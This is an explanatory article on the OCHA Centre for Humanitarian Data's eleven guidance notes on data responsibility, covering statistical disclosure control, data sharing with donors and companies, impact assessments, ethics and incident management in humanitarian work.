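# The OCHA Centre for Humanitarian Data's guidance notes on data responsibility

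## What the guidance notes are and how the series was produced

The guidance notes on data responsibility are eleven short documents that advise aid organisations on handling information about people in crises. The Centre for Humanitarian Data published them between August 2019 and August 2023. The Centre belongs to OCHA, the UN Office for the Coordination of Humanitarian Affairs, which coordinates the international response to wars and natural disasters.

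Most aid organisations collect data for their own programmes, such as how many families need shelter or what people are eating. OCHA combines this data into a single picture of the emergency, so it handles a great deal of data that others collected. Its Centre for Humanitarian Data also runs the Humanitarian Data Exchange (HDX), a platform on which organisations share datasets about crises. HDX held 9,805 datasets in 2019, and a search for the word "survey" returned 1,198 of them, according to *Statistical Disclosure Control*, the first of the Centre's guidance notes.

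### The basic terms

Data responsibility means managing personal and non-personal data safely, ethically and effectively in a humanitarian response. The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *OCHA Data Responsibility Guidelines* (2021) define these three terms. Safe management keeps data secure, respects human rights and causes no harm. Ethical management follows the established standards of humanitarian and data ethics. Effective management achieves the purpose for which an organisation gathered the data, so storing data securely but never using it is not enough. Data responsibility is broader than data protection, which concerns privacy and personal data, and data security, which concerns keeping any data confidential, intact and available.

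Personal data is information about a person who can be identified, directly or indirectly, for instance from a name, an identity number or a location. All other data is non-personal, including food prices, road conditions, lists of which organisation works where, and anonymised records about people. Some non-personal data still identifies a group. For example, a table of households by religion and village may show where a minority lives without identifying any individual.

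Data, personal or not, is sensitive if exposing it is likely to cause harm in a given context. The Centre's standard example is the location of medical facilities. A list of hospitals contains no patient names, but publishing it during a war can expose patients and staff to attack. Publishing the same list after a natural disaster is usually safe.

The Inter-Agency Standing Committee (IASC), the forum in which UN and other aid organisations agree common policy, defines sensitive data more broadly. Its *Data Responsibility in Humanitarian Action* (2023) counts data as sensitive if exposing it would probably harm a person, hamper an organisation's work or damage public perceptions of that organisation. Read literally, the last criterion covers data that would merely embarrass an aid agency, which fits poorly with the sector's promises of openness.

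### Why the Centre started the series

In March 2018 the Centre surveyed OCHA staff who worked with data, and fewer than one in five said their office had guidance on personal or sensitive data (Centre for Humanitarian Data, *Data Responsibility Guidelines*, 2019). OCHA released that document in March 2019 as the working draft of the OCHA Guidelines. Many organisations already had rules for personal data, but when the Centre introduced the draft, it argued that they lacked guidance on other sensitive material, such as survey results and maps that can put people at risk without revealing who they are.

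The draft ran to more than seventy pages, and the Centre conceded that it might seem overwhelming. The notes were meant to add practical help on single issues, processes and tools. In March 2019 the Centre held open calls on managing critical incidents and on partnerships with companies, because it thought both subjects needed more work. It published a note on each within a year.

The Centre planned eight notes for 2019 and 2020, with funding from DG ECHO, the European Commission's department for civil protection and humanitarian aid. It wrote them with different outside partners depending on the subject. For the second note, *Data Incident Management*, it worked with Nathaniel Raymond, a lecturer at Yale University, and three Yale students. For the note on impact assessments, it worked with the campaign group Privacy International, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and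 UN Global Pulse, the UN's data innovation initiative. Privacy International says in *Assessing data management activities in the humanitarian sector* that it joined because aid workers were not systematically recording the risks of new technologies, and so failed to reduce them or to drop plans that were too risky.

The incident note follows the usual form. Its five pages open with a box of key takeaways, followed by definitions, two invented scenarios, a step-by-step procedure and a list of areas in which organisations should invest. Other notes use real cases. Capacity4dev's *Are you interested in managing the risk of re-identification of individuals* (2019), a notice on a European Commission forum, mentions that the first note includes short case studies from the UN refugee agency (UNHCR) and REACH, an initiative that runs needs assessments.

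The notes are not binding. In the incident note, the Centre "recommends" and "encourages" but sets no deadlines or penalties, and it asks organisations to share their experience by email. DG ECHO's funding adds no authority, since the same note carries a disclaimer that its views are not the European Union's official opinion.

### The eleven notes

The table gives the date on which the Centre for Humanitarian Data posted each note in its online library. The questions for the first eight notes draw on the summaries in *Guidance notes*, a page kept by ALNAP, a learning network of humanitarian organisations.

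| Note | Posted | Known partners | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Statistical disclosure control | 7 August 2019 | UNHCR and REACH (case studies) | How can an organisation make it harder to work out whom a survey record describes? |
| 2. Data incident management | 16 August 2019 | Yale University | What should staff do when the handling of data has caused harm, or could? |
| 3. Data responsibility in public-private partnerships | 3 February 2020 | – | How should aid organisations and companies design joint data and technology projects? |
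| 4. Humanitarian data ethics | 3 February 2020 | – | How can staff spot, assess and manage ethical problems in data projects? |
| 5. Data impact assessments | 14 July 2020 | Privacy International, ICRC, UN Global Pulse | Does an activity need an assessment, and what tools exist? |
| 6. Data responsibility in cash and voucher assistance | 10 December 2020 | CaLP, NORCAP/Norwegian Refugee Council | What data risks come with giving people money, and what reduces them? |
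| 7. Responsible data sharing with donors | 23 December 2020 | – | Why do donors want data, and how can organisations share it responsibly? |
| 8. Responsible approaches to data sharing | 28 December 2020 | – | Which non-personal data is sensitive, and how can an organisation classify it? |
| Data security in operational data management | 27 October 2022 | Privacy International, Yale University | What threatens data in daily work, and what should staff and organisations do? |
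| Implications of cyber threats for humanitarians | 12 April 2023 | – | Where is the sector weak against cyberattack, and what should its organisations do together? |
| Data responsibility and accountability to affected people | 14 August 2023 | – | How can organisations handle feedback and complaints without harming those who give them? |

The ethics note's publication date is uncertain. OCHA and the IASC both cite it as 2019, but the Centre posted it in February 2020.

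The series stopped for almost two years after the eighth note. When it resumed, the Government of Switzerland replaced DG ECHO as the funder, and shorter tip sheets appeared alongside the notes. The publications that the Centre for Humanitarian Data listed up to March 2025 do not include a twelfth note. By then, the team had turned to translating the existing notes and producing other kinds of document. In February 2025 it issued a working draft on data responsibility when an organisation rapidly scales down or closes its operations. The Data Responsibility Working Group's *Checklist sur la responsabilité des données* addresses similar issues and tells staff to consult legal, security or data protection specialists before they keep, transfer or destroy data.

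### Cash, security and cyber threats

Cash and voucher assistance gives people money, or coupons for goods, instead of food parcels and tents. To pay someone, an organisation usually has to know who they are. The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Guidance Note on Data Responsibility in Cash and Voucher Assistance* recommends six actions. Organisations should map who holds and exchanges data in a response's cash programmes, and agree an information sharing protocol that sets out what data they share, with whom and under what conditions. They should sign separate agreements for exchanging personal data. They should also carry out a data impact assessment, which is a structured review of expected benefits and risks, prepare procedures for data incidents, and track progress through the bodies that coordinate aid in the country. The Centre asks for an impact assessment of every cash intervention.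 This is stricter than its general note on assessments from five months earlier, which helps organisations decide whether to do one.

The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Guidance Note on Data Security in Operational Data Management* followed a cyberattack on ICRC servers holding data from the Red Cross and Red Crescent service that restores contact between separated relatives. The note describes common threats, including interception, tracking and unauthorised access, and advises organisations to identify and address their own weak points, especially in conflict zones. It recommends good habits for individual staff and investment by their employers. The Centre's *Tip Sheet on Data Security in OCHA Data Management*, a companion for OCHA's own employees, gives examples of these habits, such as limiting access to sensitive data to a few people, encrypting emails, setting a date for destroying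 each dataset, and sending the password for an emailed document by text message.

Six months later, the Centre's *Guidance Note on the Implications of Cyber Threats for Humanitarians* addressed much the same danger from a management perspective. It lists the sector's common weaknesses as flawed infrastructure, poor basic security and digital literacy, human error and a lack of coordination. It recommends that organisations treat cybersecurity as a matter for every department, prepare for attacks, train staff and work more closely with one another. These are budget and leadership decisions, so a field officer who handles data will find more to act on in the security note.

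### The accountability note and its borrowed tools

In the humanitarian sector, accountability to affected people means listening to people in a crisis, explaining decisions to them and giving them a way to complain. This work generates a lot of data, such as hotline calls, perception surveys and records of rumours. The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Data Responsibility and Accountability to Affected People in Humanitarian Action* (2023) describes several risks. If sensitive data is exposed, affected people can face retaliation or stigma. A company that supplies a chat channel may use the conversations for its own business. An unrepresentative survey can misdirect an entire response, and poor coordination can force people to tell the same painful story again.

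The Centre recommends that an organisation carry out a data impact assessment before an activity starts. The findings then inform a written operating procedure, which states who does what, why the organisation needs the data, how people can learn what happens to their information or ask for its deletion, and when staff will destroy the data. A diagram of the data flows helps reveal gaps. A shared registry records which organisations manage which data and how sensitive it is. Partners that exchange personal or highly sensitive data should sign a data sharing agreement. The organisation also needs a procedure for incidents and a log of how it handled them.

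Two of these tools come directly from earlier notes, to which the Centre refers readers: the July 2020 note on impact assessments and the August 2019 note on incidents. The cash note had already recommended both tools, along with data sharing agreements. By 2023 the Centre was applying a stable set of tools to new areas of work. The accountability note itself has only a paragraph on each tool.

The note describes two cases. In Afghanistan, aid organisations set up a common platform for community feedback after the authorities banned Afghan women from working for NGOs in December 2022. The working group in charge carried out an impact assessment and wrote a procedure under which the platform stores no personal data. In Syria, a similar group drew data flow diagrams before expanding a complaints hotline, and used them to find faults in how complaints were handled. The Syrian safeguards, including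 encrypted transfers and restricted access, were still only planned when the note was published. Both cases show that field teams could carry out the recommended steps, but the Centre gives no results from either, so it is unclear whether the steps prevented harm.

### How the notes differ from the two frameworks

The OCHA Guidelines are the most binding of these documents. They are an internal document for OCHA staff, mainly in the field, and OCHA describes them as its "minimum standard". They also cover data that other organisations manage in activities OCHA coordinates, such as joint needs assessments. Staff tested the working draft in ten operational contexts before OCHA agreed the final text in October 2021. The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *The OCHA Data Responsibility Guidelines* lists the changes made after the trials: simpler templates, a defined accountability structure, principles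 matching those of the IASC, and a clearer distinction between OCHA's roles in the whole response, in each sector and in its own offices.

The IASC Guidance is for everyone in the humanitarian system, including NGOs, governments and private contractors. The Centre developed it with UNHCR, the International Organization for Migration and other partners, and called it the first system-wide guidance of its kind. The IASC endorsed it in February 2021 and revised it in April 2023, after 125 practitioners in more than 50 countries answered a survey. The IASC states that the guidance's principles "do not represent a compliance standard", and where they conflict with the law or an organisation's own policies, the law or the policy prevails.

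Data incidents are an example of this difference. In the incident note, the Centre suggests that any organisation write a procedure. The IASC says that organisations should have safeguards to prevent, report and respond to security breaches, and refers them to the Centre's note for details. Of these provisions, only the one in the 2021 OCHA Guidelines assigns a task to a specific office. OCHA is responsible for keeping a registry of incidents in each response and for reporting on it to the Humanitarian Country Team, the group of senior aid officials who lead the response.

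The notes have also influenced the frameworks. The Centre published the cash note two months before the IASC endorsed its guidance, and all six of the note's actions closely resemble ones among the eight that the IASC recommended. The Centre was working on both texts in 2020, which probably explains the similarity.

OCHA revised its Guidelines in January 2025. The Centre for Humanitarian Data reports that OCHA made four changes. OCHA aligned the principles and actions with the IASC's 2023 edition and added detail on its own role in working groups on subjects such as cash, accountability and access to people in need. It also explained how it should comply with the UN Secretariat's data protection and privacy policy, issued in March 2024 (United Nations, 2024), and simplified the templates again. OCHA had promised in the 2021 text to revise the Guidelines every two years, but this revision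 took more than three. The Centre now says it will revise them "as needed".

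## Deciding what data to release and who may see it

An organisation that has surveyed people in a crisis can publish the results, share them with a few partners or keep them to itself. Three of the Centre's notes help with this choice. The note on statistical disclosure control covers survey records about people, the note on data sharing covers non-personal data, and the donor note covers requests for data from the governments that pay for aid.

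### Why removing names is not enough

Microdata consists of records on individual people, households or organisations, such as the responses to a household survey. Aid organisations routinely delete names and identity numbers before sharing microdata, but the remaining answers can still reveal who a record describes. *Measuring Risk*, a chapter of a technical guide to the subject, gives the example of a respondent who is male, 14 and married. Many people fit each description, but very few fit all three, so a neighbour might recognise him. Specialists call this re-identification, and they call characteristics such as age, sex and marital status key variables.

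The Centre for Humanitarian Data warns of three kinds of disclosure:

- Identity disclosure happens when someone links a known person to a record. They can then read all of that person's other answers.
- Attribute disclosure happens when someone learns a new fact about a person. If a hospital's data shows that every female patient aged 56 to 60 has cancer, anyone who knows a patient of that age learns her diagnosis without finding her record.
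- Inferential disclosure happens when the data lets someone guess a fact about a person more accurately than before, such as their income from their housing and job.

Statistical disclosure control (SDC) techniques measure and lower the risk of re-identification, with some loss of information. In a revised version of its note, the Centre added that SDC is not specifically designed to prevent inferential disclosure. *Measuring Risk* gives the usual reason, which is that researchers want microdata to draw inferences from, and these inferences tend to predict individuals poorly. That poor accuracy is less reassuring in a war, where an armed group may act on a guess about a whole village.

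### The three steps, with an example

The Centre divides statistical disclosure control (SDC) into three steps. Staff first estimate the probability of re-identification and decide whether it is acceptable, usually setting a stricter limit in a conflict than after a natural disaster. They then treat the data to lower that risk. Perturbative methods alter values so that an outsider cannot be sure which are true. Non-perturbative methods reduce detail without making values false, for instance by merging categories or deleting some answers. Finally, staff measure the remaining risk and how much information was lost in the treatment.

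In an invented example, a survey file gives each respondent's district, age group and ethnicity. In one district, 20 people from a minority are aged 15 to 17, and one of them took part in the survey. An outsider trying to identify that respondent has 20 candidates, so a guess has a 5% chance of being right. In general, if F people in the population share a respondent's combination of key variables, the simple risk is 1/F. A limit of 3% requires an F of at least 34, since 1/33 is slightly more than 3%.

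Suppose another 30 people from the minority are aged 18 to 24. If the organisation merges the two age groups, F rises to 50 and the risk falls to 2%. But analysts can no longer separate children from adults, so they can't count the girls in the district who married before 18.

### How the software estimates the risk

In a real crisis, F is rarely known. The Centre and UNHCR estimate the risk with sdcMicro, a free package for the statistical software R. The Centre's note refers readers to *Statistical Disclosure Control for Microdata*, a World Bank manual for the package by Benschop and Welch. The manual's companion guide, which contains *Measuring Risk*, covers the full theory.

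A respondent's sample weight is the number of people in the population whom he or she represents. Adding up the weights of all respondents with the same combination of characteristics gives an estimate of F. In the guide's example, two employed urban women with incomplete secondary education have weights of 180 each, so F is about 360 and the simple risk is 1/360, or 0.28%.

Because this F is only an estimate, *Measuring Risk* recommends a Bayesian calculation that accounts for the range of values F might have. It argues that the simple formula tends to overstate the risk, but its own table suggests the opposite. One woman, the only respondent with her combination, represents 215 people. The simple formula puts her risk at 0.47%, while the table gives 2.51%. A combination that appears once in a sample may also be very rare in the population, and the Bayesian figure reflects that possibility.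 The minimum of 34 people therefore applies only when F is known. In the same table, a lone respondent who represents 180 people has a risk of 2.9%, just under a 3% limit.

Other assumptions push the estimates up. One is that the outsider already has an accurate, up-to-date file listing every respondent by name, which is seldom true. But recognising one member of a household can expose the rest. If three relatives have individual risks of 2%, 3% and 3%, the chance that an outsider identifies at least one of them is 7.8%.

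The Centre's 3% limit applies to the dataset as a whole. Its *Read the Assessment Results* explains that this "global risk" is commonly the average of the individual risks, so a few people in a dataset that passes may still be at high risk of being identified. For example, if 990 people in a file of 1,000 each have a risk of 1% and the other ten are certain to be identified, the average is just under 2%, which is within the limit.

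The HDX team therefore also looks at individual scores and at k-anonymity, which requires at least k records to share each combination of key variables. The Centre recommends a k of three for public data. This does not rule out attribute disclosure, because all three people who share a combination may have reported the same illness. *Measuring Risk* describes a further test, l-diversity, which requires a minimum number of different answers to each sensitive question within every group that shares a combination.

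### What treatment costs

The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Step-by-Step Guide to SDC using sdcMicro* applies the techniques to a practice file of 7,005 records with seven key variables, including district, ethnicity and the age of the head of household. At first, 3,255 records had a combination of values for these variables that no other record shared, and the global risk was 99.24%. Merging ages into ten-year groups and household sizes into bands of five reduced the risk to 24.90%. The Centre then deleted individual values until at least three records shared each combination. This reduced the risk to 3.93%, which was still too high for HDX.

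The deletions removed 13% of the district names and 123 ethnicity values. All but one of those 123 came from outside the largest ethnic group, and the smaller groups lost 27% of their ethnicity values. One group of five people disappeared entirely. Because rare combinations are the easiest to recognise, this kind of treatment tends to erase minorities from the data, which makes it harder for an analyst to check whether aid reaches them equally.

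The percentages are a poor guide to real surveys. Some weights in the practice file are as low as 0.146, although each respondent must represent at least one person. Someone probably rescaled the weights for another purpose, which makes F too small and the estimated risk too high.

### What happened to datasets on HDX

In its August 2019 note, the Centre reports the results of assessing datasets that organisations had uploaded to HDX since the start of 2018.

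| Stage | Datasets |
|---|---|
| Assessed by the Centre | 59 |
| Judged too risky to publish | 38 |
| Contributor agreed to SDC | 14 |
| Made public after SDC | 5 |

The HDX team reduced the risk to 5% or less in all 14 datasets it treated, but contributors removed nine of them or shared them privately. The 24 datasets whose contributors did not agree to SDC were also removed or shared privately, although many of those organisations took their own precautions, such as deleting sensitive questions. SDC led to publication for only five of the 38 risky datasets. The Centre does not explain why the nine treated datasets were not published, so it is unclear whether they had lost too much value or the contributors were still worried.

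By the time the note came out, the Centre had lowered its default limit from 5% to 3%. Under the simple formula, this raised the required F from 20 people to 34. The Centre still sets the exact limit for each dataset together with the contributor.

UNHCR's experience shows why someone who knows the subject has to take part. Its data specialists would normally have grouped ages into brackets before releasing its nutrition surveys. But nutritionists need a child's age in years and months to assess malnutrition, so the team kept the ages and removed the birth and survey dates. This reduced the risk to an acceptable level without making the data useless to its main users.

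REACH thought it could run the software fairly easily at headquarters and in the field. It expected the bottleneck to be human decisions, such as which variables to remove and how to explain the results. It also worried that staff would rely too much on the risk score and stop thinking critically about other dangers. The worry is reasonable, since the score depends on which key variables staff choose. If they overlook one that a neighbour or a militia could observe, the score will understate the risk.

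HDX has since begun screening every upload. Pouye and Sahlu, describing the HDX team's procedure, explain that contributors must state whether a file contains microdata, and staff also check. If staff find sensitive information, they block downloads while they assess the risk. The team publishes data with a global risk below 3%. If the risk is higher, the team discusses treatment with the contributor or suggests publishing only a description of the dataset, so that people must request the data. The contributor then decides on each request.

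Checking a large spreadsheet by hand could take several hours, so the Centre for Humanitarian Data also added an automated tool. Its *Introducing DLP* describes how the Centre adapted a commercial service with more than 120 built-in categories of sensitive information. The Centre uses the tool only to find and classify such information, and relies on sdcMicro and its own staff to assess the risk.

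### Sensitive data about places and groups

Statistical disclosure control (SDC) does little to protect a list of clinics or a map of aid deliveries, because neither contains data on respondents who could be re-identified. The Centre for Humanitarian Data worked with the Joint IDP Profiling Service, which supports the collection of data on internally displaced people, to write its note on approaches to data sharing. Most non-personal data is safe to publish, so a blanket restriction would deprive the humanitarian response of useful information.

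The note recommends that organisations weigh four factors: utility (how useful the data would be to others), sensitivity (what harm its exposure could cause), capacity (whether the people involved can manage it safely) and governance (which rules and agreements apply). It also recommends considering the most open option first and restricting access only if one of these factors makes that necessary.

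The Centre's standard example is the location of medical facilities. In a war, ambulance crews need the exact locations, but publishing them would be dangerous. An organisation might publish the number of clinics in each province and give the exact locations only to health agencies that have agreed to protect them. If one of those agencies kept its files on an unprotected shared drive, its weak capacity to protect data would be a reason to withhold the locations from it, even though it needed them.

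The OCHA Guidelines include a sensitivity classification to make such judgements consistent. It helps staff grade types of data in a particular crisis by how likely exposure is to cause harm and how severe that harm would be. The grade then guides how they share the data. The Centre for Humanitarian Data also refers HDX contributors to this classification.

A classification works best when all the agencies in a response agree on it, since withholding locations achieves little if another agency publishes them. In Somalia, OCHA and the country's senior aid officials included a classification in their information sharing protocol, according to OCHA's *Towards enhanced data responsibility in humanitarian action*. Unlike SDC, classification produces no risk score, and its quality depends on how well the people who agree on the grades understand local dangers.

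### When the donor asks for the data

Governments that fund aid have always wanted to know how organisations spend it. The Centre for Humanitarian Data observed in its donor note that they had begun to request data that could be sensitive. It wrote the note with the think tank ODI, the ICRC and the Swiss foreign ministry, after the first of two dialogues organised through Wilton Park, a British forum for policy discussions. The note recommends that donors and aid organisations:

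- clarify the formal and informal rules under which they collect and share detailed data
- make requests for sensitive data formal and standardised
- invest in the data management skills of their staff and organisations
- adopt common principles for how donors manage data.

These recommendations did not establish what donors were requesting or why. The ICRC, the Swiss government and the Centre commissioned two studies to find out, and discussed the results at a second Wilton Park meeting in September 2021. The Centre reports that the Global Public Policy Institute studied how the risks might arise in practice, while the University of Manchester studied how and why donors ask for data.

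For the Manchester study, *Data Sharing Between Humanitarian Organisations and Donors* (2022), Larissa Fast analysed 77 documents, including contracts and reporting templates, and interviewed 27 people from 17 organisations, six of which were donor governments. Few of the documents had explicit clauses on data sharing, and most used the word "data" without defining it. A clause that entitles a donor to examine all project documents could therefore cover anything from a budget to a list of aid recipients. One organisation told Fast that a local partner had sent it sensitive personal data unprompted, because the partner always shared everything with its donors.

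Donors say they need data because they spend public money, answer to parliaments and auditors, and face closer scrutiny after every fraud scandal. They want evidence that aid reaches the intended people, especially in places their own staff cannot visit. Some also ask for figures by sex, age and disability to encourage organisations to consider these groups when designing projects. Aid organisations accepted much of this reasoning, and many requests were for totals that identify nobody. Requests for individual records arose mainly in cash programmes, case management, counter-terrorism checks and monitoring by outside firms, which may need phone numbers to ask people whether aid arrived.

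The agencies argue for restraint partly because detailed records raise the risk of re-identification. People may also stop trusting the organisation that collected their information if they suspect that a foreign government will use it for other purposes. Donors told Fast that they passed only totals or low-sensitivity data to other departments, and that they knew of no requests from intelligence agencies. This is weak reassurance, because aid officials would not necessarily know about such requests. Consent is also a difficulty, because people who gave their details to receive food may never have agreed to let a donor see them.

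Fast also found that some donors requested more detail than they used. One said that staff "just tick yes/no" when the information arrives, and others lacked the time or skills to analyse it. Collecting extra data to satisfy a donor creates a risk for the people described and may bring no benefit, which undermines the argument for routine requests but not for a specific check on whether aid arrived. Fast's interviewees suggested that donors explain exactly why they need data, and that organisations sometimes offer evidence of how they collected it instead of the data itself.

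Donors said that organisations could refuse a request if they gave a good reason. Interviewees thought that in practice refusing was easiest for the ICRC and UN agencies and hardest for NGOs, particularly those that depended on a few funders. Fast interviewed only people based centrally, mostly at headquarters, so the study may miss some of the pressure on field staff. One interviewee suspected that donors approached field offices because those offices were more likely to agree.

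The dialogue led to a *Principled Framework for Responsible Data Sharing Between Humanitarian Organizations and Donors*. The convenors planned to invite donors and aid organisations to endorse it from April 2022. Cassard, Campo and Belina, who represented the three convening institutions, describe its six guidelines:

1. Keep affected people at the centre, tell them about the sharing, and let them see, correct or delete their data.
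2. State the purpose of every request and share no more than it requires.
3. Agree technical and procedural requirements at the start of a partnership.
4. Identify and reduce risks together for as long as the sharing continues.
5. Train staff and give them clear instructions.
6. Support research, learning and accountability.

The framework develops the donor note's call for common principles and explicitly includes the people whose data is at stake. Its second guideline addresses the unexplained requests that Fast documented. But the framework is not a legal document, as Cassard and colleagues make clear. A small NGO can cite it when a donor asks for a list of names, but the NGO still risks displeasing the government that funds its work.

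## Judging risks before a project starts and handling incidents afterwards

An organisation can restrict access to data it holds, but some data is too dangerous to collect. Suppose an NGO wants to survey 2,000 displaced families in a town near a front line so that it can deliver tents. It plans to record each family's needs, ethnicity and exact location. Four of the Centre's notes help with such a project. They cover impact assessments, partnerships with companies, ethics and data incidents.

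### When a project needs an impact assessment

The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Data Impact Assessments* (2020) gives staff five questions for deciding whether to assess an activity:

1. Does a law or regulation require an assessment?
2. Does the organisation's own policy require one?
3. Will the activity involve sensitive data?
4. Is the context particularly sensitive, for instance because an armed group would value the data or because one partner has far more power than the others?
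5. Will the activity be systematic or large-scale, like the registration of aid recipients across a whole country?

A project needs an assessment if any of the five answers is "yes". If all are "no", the Centre still recommends thinking briefly about benefits and risks. The tent survey needs an assessment even if the law doesn't require one, because a list of where an ethnic group lives is sensitive and the town is near the fighting. Few projects in a war would get five noes. The cash note requires an assessment of every intervention, but paying people usually involves data that could harm them if it leaked, so this rule differs less from the five-question test than it seems to.

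The Centre advises staff to look for an earlier assessment of a similar activity, because they may then only need to examine the differences. It also advises them to consider anything that went wrong during the earlier activity, such as a data breach.

### Choosing an assessment and acting on the result

Deciding which kind of assessment to use is harder. The Centre cites a review of 55 public guidance documents that found 22 different approaches. Their names don't reliably show what they cover. One organisation's "risk assessment" covers physical danger, human rights and expected benefits, while another's covers only what could go wrong.

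The Centre therefore suggests choosing a type of assessment by its focus. Data protection and privacy assessments mostly check an activity against laws and rules. Human rights assessments also consider other rights, such as the right to life. Assessments of risks, harms and benefits compare the good an activity might do with the likelihood and severity of harm. The Centre refers readers to a data protection template from the ICRC and the Brussels Privacy Hub, and to a tool from UN Global Pulse that covers both human rights and data privacy.

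UN Global Pulse used its tool to assess a project that mapped structures in refugee settlements by applying neural networks to satellite images. Legal, policy, technical and programme staff found that the images could reveal where vulnerable groups lived, which might expose people to persecution or death. An error or bias in the software could also leave some groups uncounted and without aid. The team reviewed how it secured and retained the data, planned staff training and limits on publishing results, and regularly re-evaluated the risks. An assessment confined to personal data could have missed both dangers because a map of buildings contains no names, and the same applies to the tent survey.

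The Centre recommends that organisations agree what each possible result will mean before they begin. This makes it harder for a team that has already spent money on a project to explain away a bad result. There are three outcomes:

- If the negative consequences are absent or negligible, the activity continues.
- If they are unacceptable, staff redesign the activity until harms and expected benefits are in balance.
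- If they are unacceptable and nothing can reduce them enough, the organisation cancels the activity.

The NGO could leave ethnicity out of its survey, record only the neighbourhood, and ask families to collect their tents from a central point. But if an armed group demanded a copy of every list in return for access to the town, these changes might not be enough, and the NGO would have to find a way to distribute tents without a survey.

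Many projects fall between the first two outcomes, with a risk that is more than negligible but worth taking. The Centre's general rule is to redesign or cancel an activity when its foreseeable risks outweigh its intended benefits, which implies that such projects may go ahead. It offers no method for weighing risks against benefits, which matters because they may fall to different people. The Centre counts efficiency as a benefit, so a survey could save an agency money while the families surveyed bear all the risk. The Centre wants assessment teams to have legal, technical and contextual expertise. It advises adapting the assessment to the concerns of vulnerable people, but does not explicitly call for them to take part.

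An assessment also goes out of date. If the front line moves, a list of neighbourhoods that was harmless may become dangerous within a month. The Centre recommends scheduling reassessments at the outset and deciding which changes would trigger an extra one. It also wants organisations to share their assessment results as far as confidentiality allows, which would help small NGOs without their own lawyer or data specialist.

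### Working with a company

Suppose a technology company offers the NGO free software for its survey. The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Data Responsibility in Public-Private Partnerships* (2020) covers five kinds of arrangement, in which a company gives money, provides free or cheap technology, lends its experts, develops a tool jointly with an aid organisation, or shares its own data. The Centre prepared the note with staff of the World Economic Forum and the Connecting Business initiative, an OCHA programme that supports business networks.

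The Centre identified six recurring problems from real partnerships, which it describes only in general terms because the cases were sensitive.

| Problem | How it arises |
|---|---|
| Reputational risk | People lose trust in an aid organisation because its partner has a record of human rights violations or handles data carelessly |
| Inappropriate technology | A commercial product does not suit the crisis, and aid staff lack the expertise to notice |
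| Data sensitivity and use | Aid staff worry about harm to people, while the company worries about its commercial secrets |
| Uncertainty about new data sources | Aid staff do not know what phone records or satellite images can tell them, and the company does not know the crisis |
| Intellectual property | The partners disagree about who owns the results, or the company uses data on refugees' spending to market its products |
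| Dependency and deference | The aid organisation cannot manage without the company, or accepts its judgement too readily |

The Centre describes companies that provide a tool free or cheaply and start charging later. By then, an NGO may depend on the tool because its staff know how to use it and years of records may be stored in it. Suppose that moving to a rival product would cost the NGO $40,000, and that the rival charges $10,000 a year. Switching would cost $80,000 over four years, so the original company could charge up to $20,000 a year, twice the rival's price, before the NGO would save money by leaving.

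An NGO's staff may defer to a company's experts even if the NGO pays for the software. The experts might promise to target aid much more accurately if the NGO gives them detailed records on each family. Staff who do not understand the analysis cannot easily tell whether the promise is realistic or what the risks are, so they may agree to something they would have refused from anyone else.

The Centre makes five recommendations:

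1. Develop shared goals that address a specific humanitarian need.
2. Investigate the company's partnerships, values, affiliations and any fines it has received.
3. Assess the benefits and risks of the partnership, and publish the outcome.
4. Sign an overall agreement, with more specific agreements for sharing or transferring data.
5. Build privacy into the technology, involve its users in the design, and test it somewhere safe before using it in the field.

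The third recommendation is the best protection against deference, provided that someone independent of the company takes part in the assessment. The guidance covers dependency less well. The Centre says the overall agreement should address goals, intellectual property, and each side's duties in handling and eventually destroying data, but it doesn't list future prices or the cost of leaving. An NGO that followed the list exactly could still become dependent on the free tool, unless it also negotiated a price for later years and the right to export its records in a usable format.

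### Ethical problems and predictive models

Some problems remain even when a project is legal and well designed. The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Humanitarian Data Ethics* covers dilemmas that are common in humanitarian work and often worse when data is involved. They include the harm that aid can do, complicity in the wrongdoing of others, the duty to protect staff, and the pursuit of cost-effectiveness. The armed group that wants a copy of the NGO's list creates such a dilemma. Handing over the list could make the NGO complicit in an attack, while refusing could leave families without shelter.

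The Centre wrote the note with O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (the mathematician Cathy O'Neil's firm), the Humanitarian Data Science and Ethics Group (led by the International Organization for Migration), and the Tilburg Institute for Law, Technology, and Society. The Data Science and Ethics Group's *A framework for the ethical use of advanced data science methods* describes it as an open group of data scientists, aid workers and ethics advocates, formed in June 2018.

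The ethics note covers work ranging from field surveys to predictive analytics, the use of data to forecast events such as food shortages. Its main concerns are validity, bias and fairness, and privacy and anonymity. All three would arise if the NGO used its survey to predict which families will need help next winter. The prediction would not be valid if it relied on a poor sign of need, such as how often a family calls the hotline. It would be biased against a neighbourhood that the survey team could not reach. A forecast for a very small group could identify its members even without their names.

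The ethics note is probably the note on predictive analytics that the Centre had announced the year before, apparently with a wider subject. In a 2019 interview with Digital Impact, a programme at Stanford University, the host said that the next notes would cover partnerships with companies, and predictive analytics and ethics. The Centre's Stuart Campo replied that the predictive analytics note would describe a proposed form of peer review and give examples of ethical use. The Centre posted the partnership and ethics notes on the same day in February 2020, and no separate note on predictive analytics followed.

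The Centre recommends that organisations establish codes of conduct for managing data, give staff common tools for identifying and debating ethical issues, and make ethical audits standard practice. The code and tools depend on staff noticing problems, so audits can help by finding those that staff missed or chose to ignore, but only if the auditor is free to report them.

The Centre had already designed something close to an audit for predictive models in its consultation draft *A Peer Review Framework for Predictive Analytics in Humanitarian Response* (2019). Under the framework, an ethical reviewer works beside a technical reviewer and an expert on the crisis. The ethical reviewer first checks whether the use of any personal data matches the consent people gave, whether anyone could be re-identified, and how the model might repeat past mistakes. The reviewer then completes an "Ethical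 Matrix", adapted from O'Neil's work, which lists those with a stake in the model (including affected people, donors and the host government) in its rows and concerns such as bias, false alarms and missed crises in its columns. The reviewer judges the consequences for each group as good, worrisome or bad, which exposes conflicts that a single accuracy score would hide. For example, a donor may find a false alarm unacceptable because it wastes money, while a missed drought is far worse for the people who go hungry. A more sensitive model would catch more droughts but raise more false alarms, so someone has to decide whose concern comes first.

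The reviewers would have had limited independence. They could not review their own organisation's models, but they were unpaid, and the ethical reviewer filled in the matrix with the organisation that submitted the model. That organisation also decided whether to publish the results, so it could keep a damning review secret and continue using the model. Such procedures rely on goodwill, and Lidén (2025), in *Ethics and the governance of digital data in humanitarian action*, argues that adopting the procedures in the IASC Guidance does not guarantee ethical conduct.

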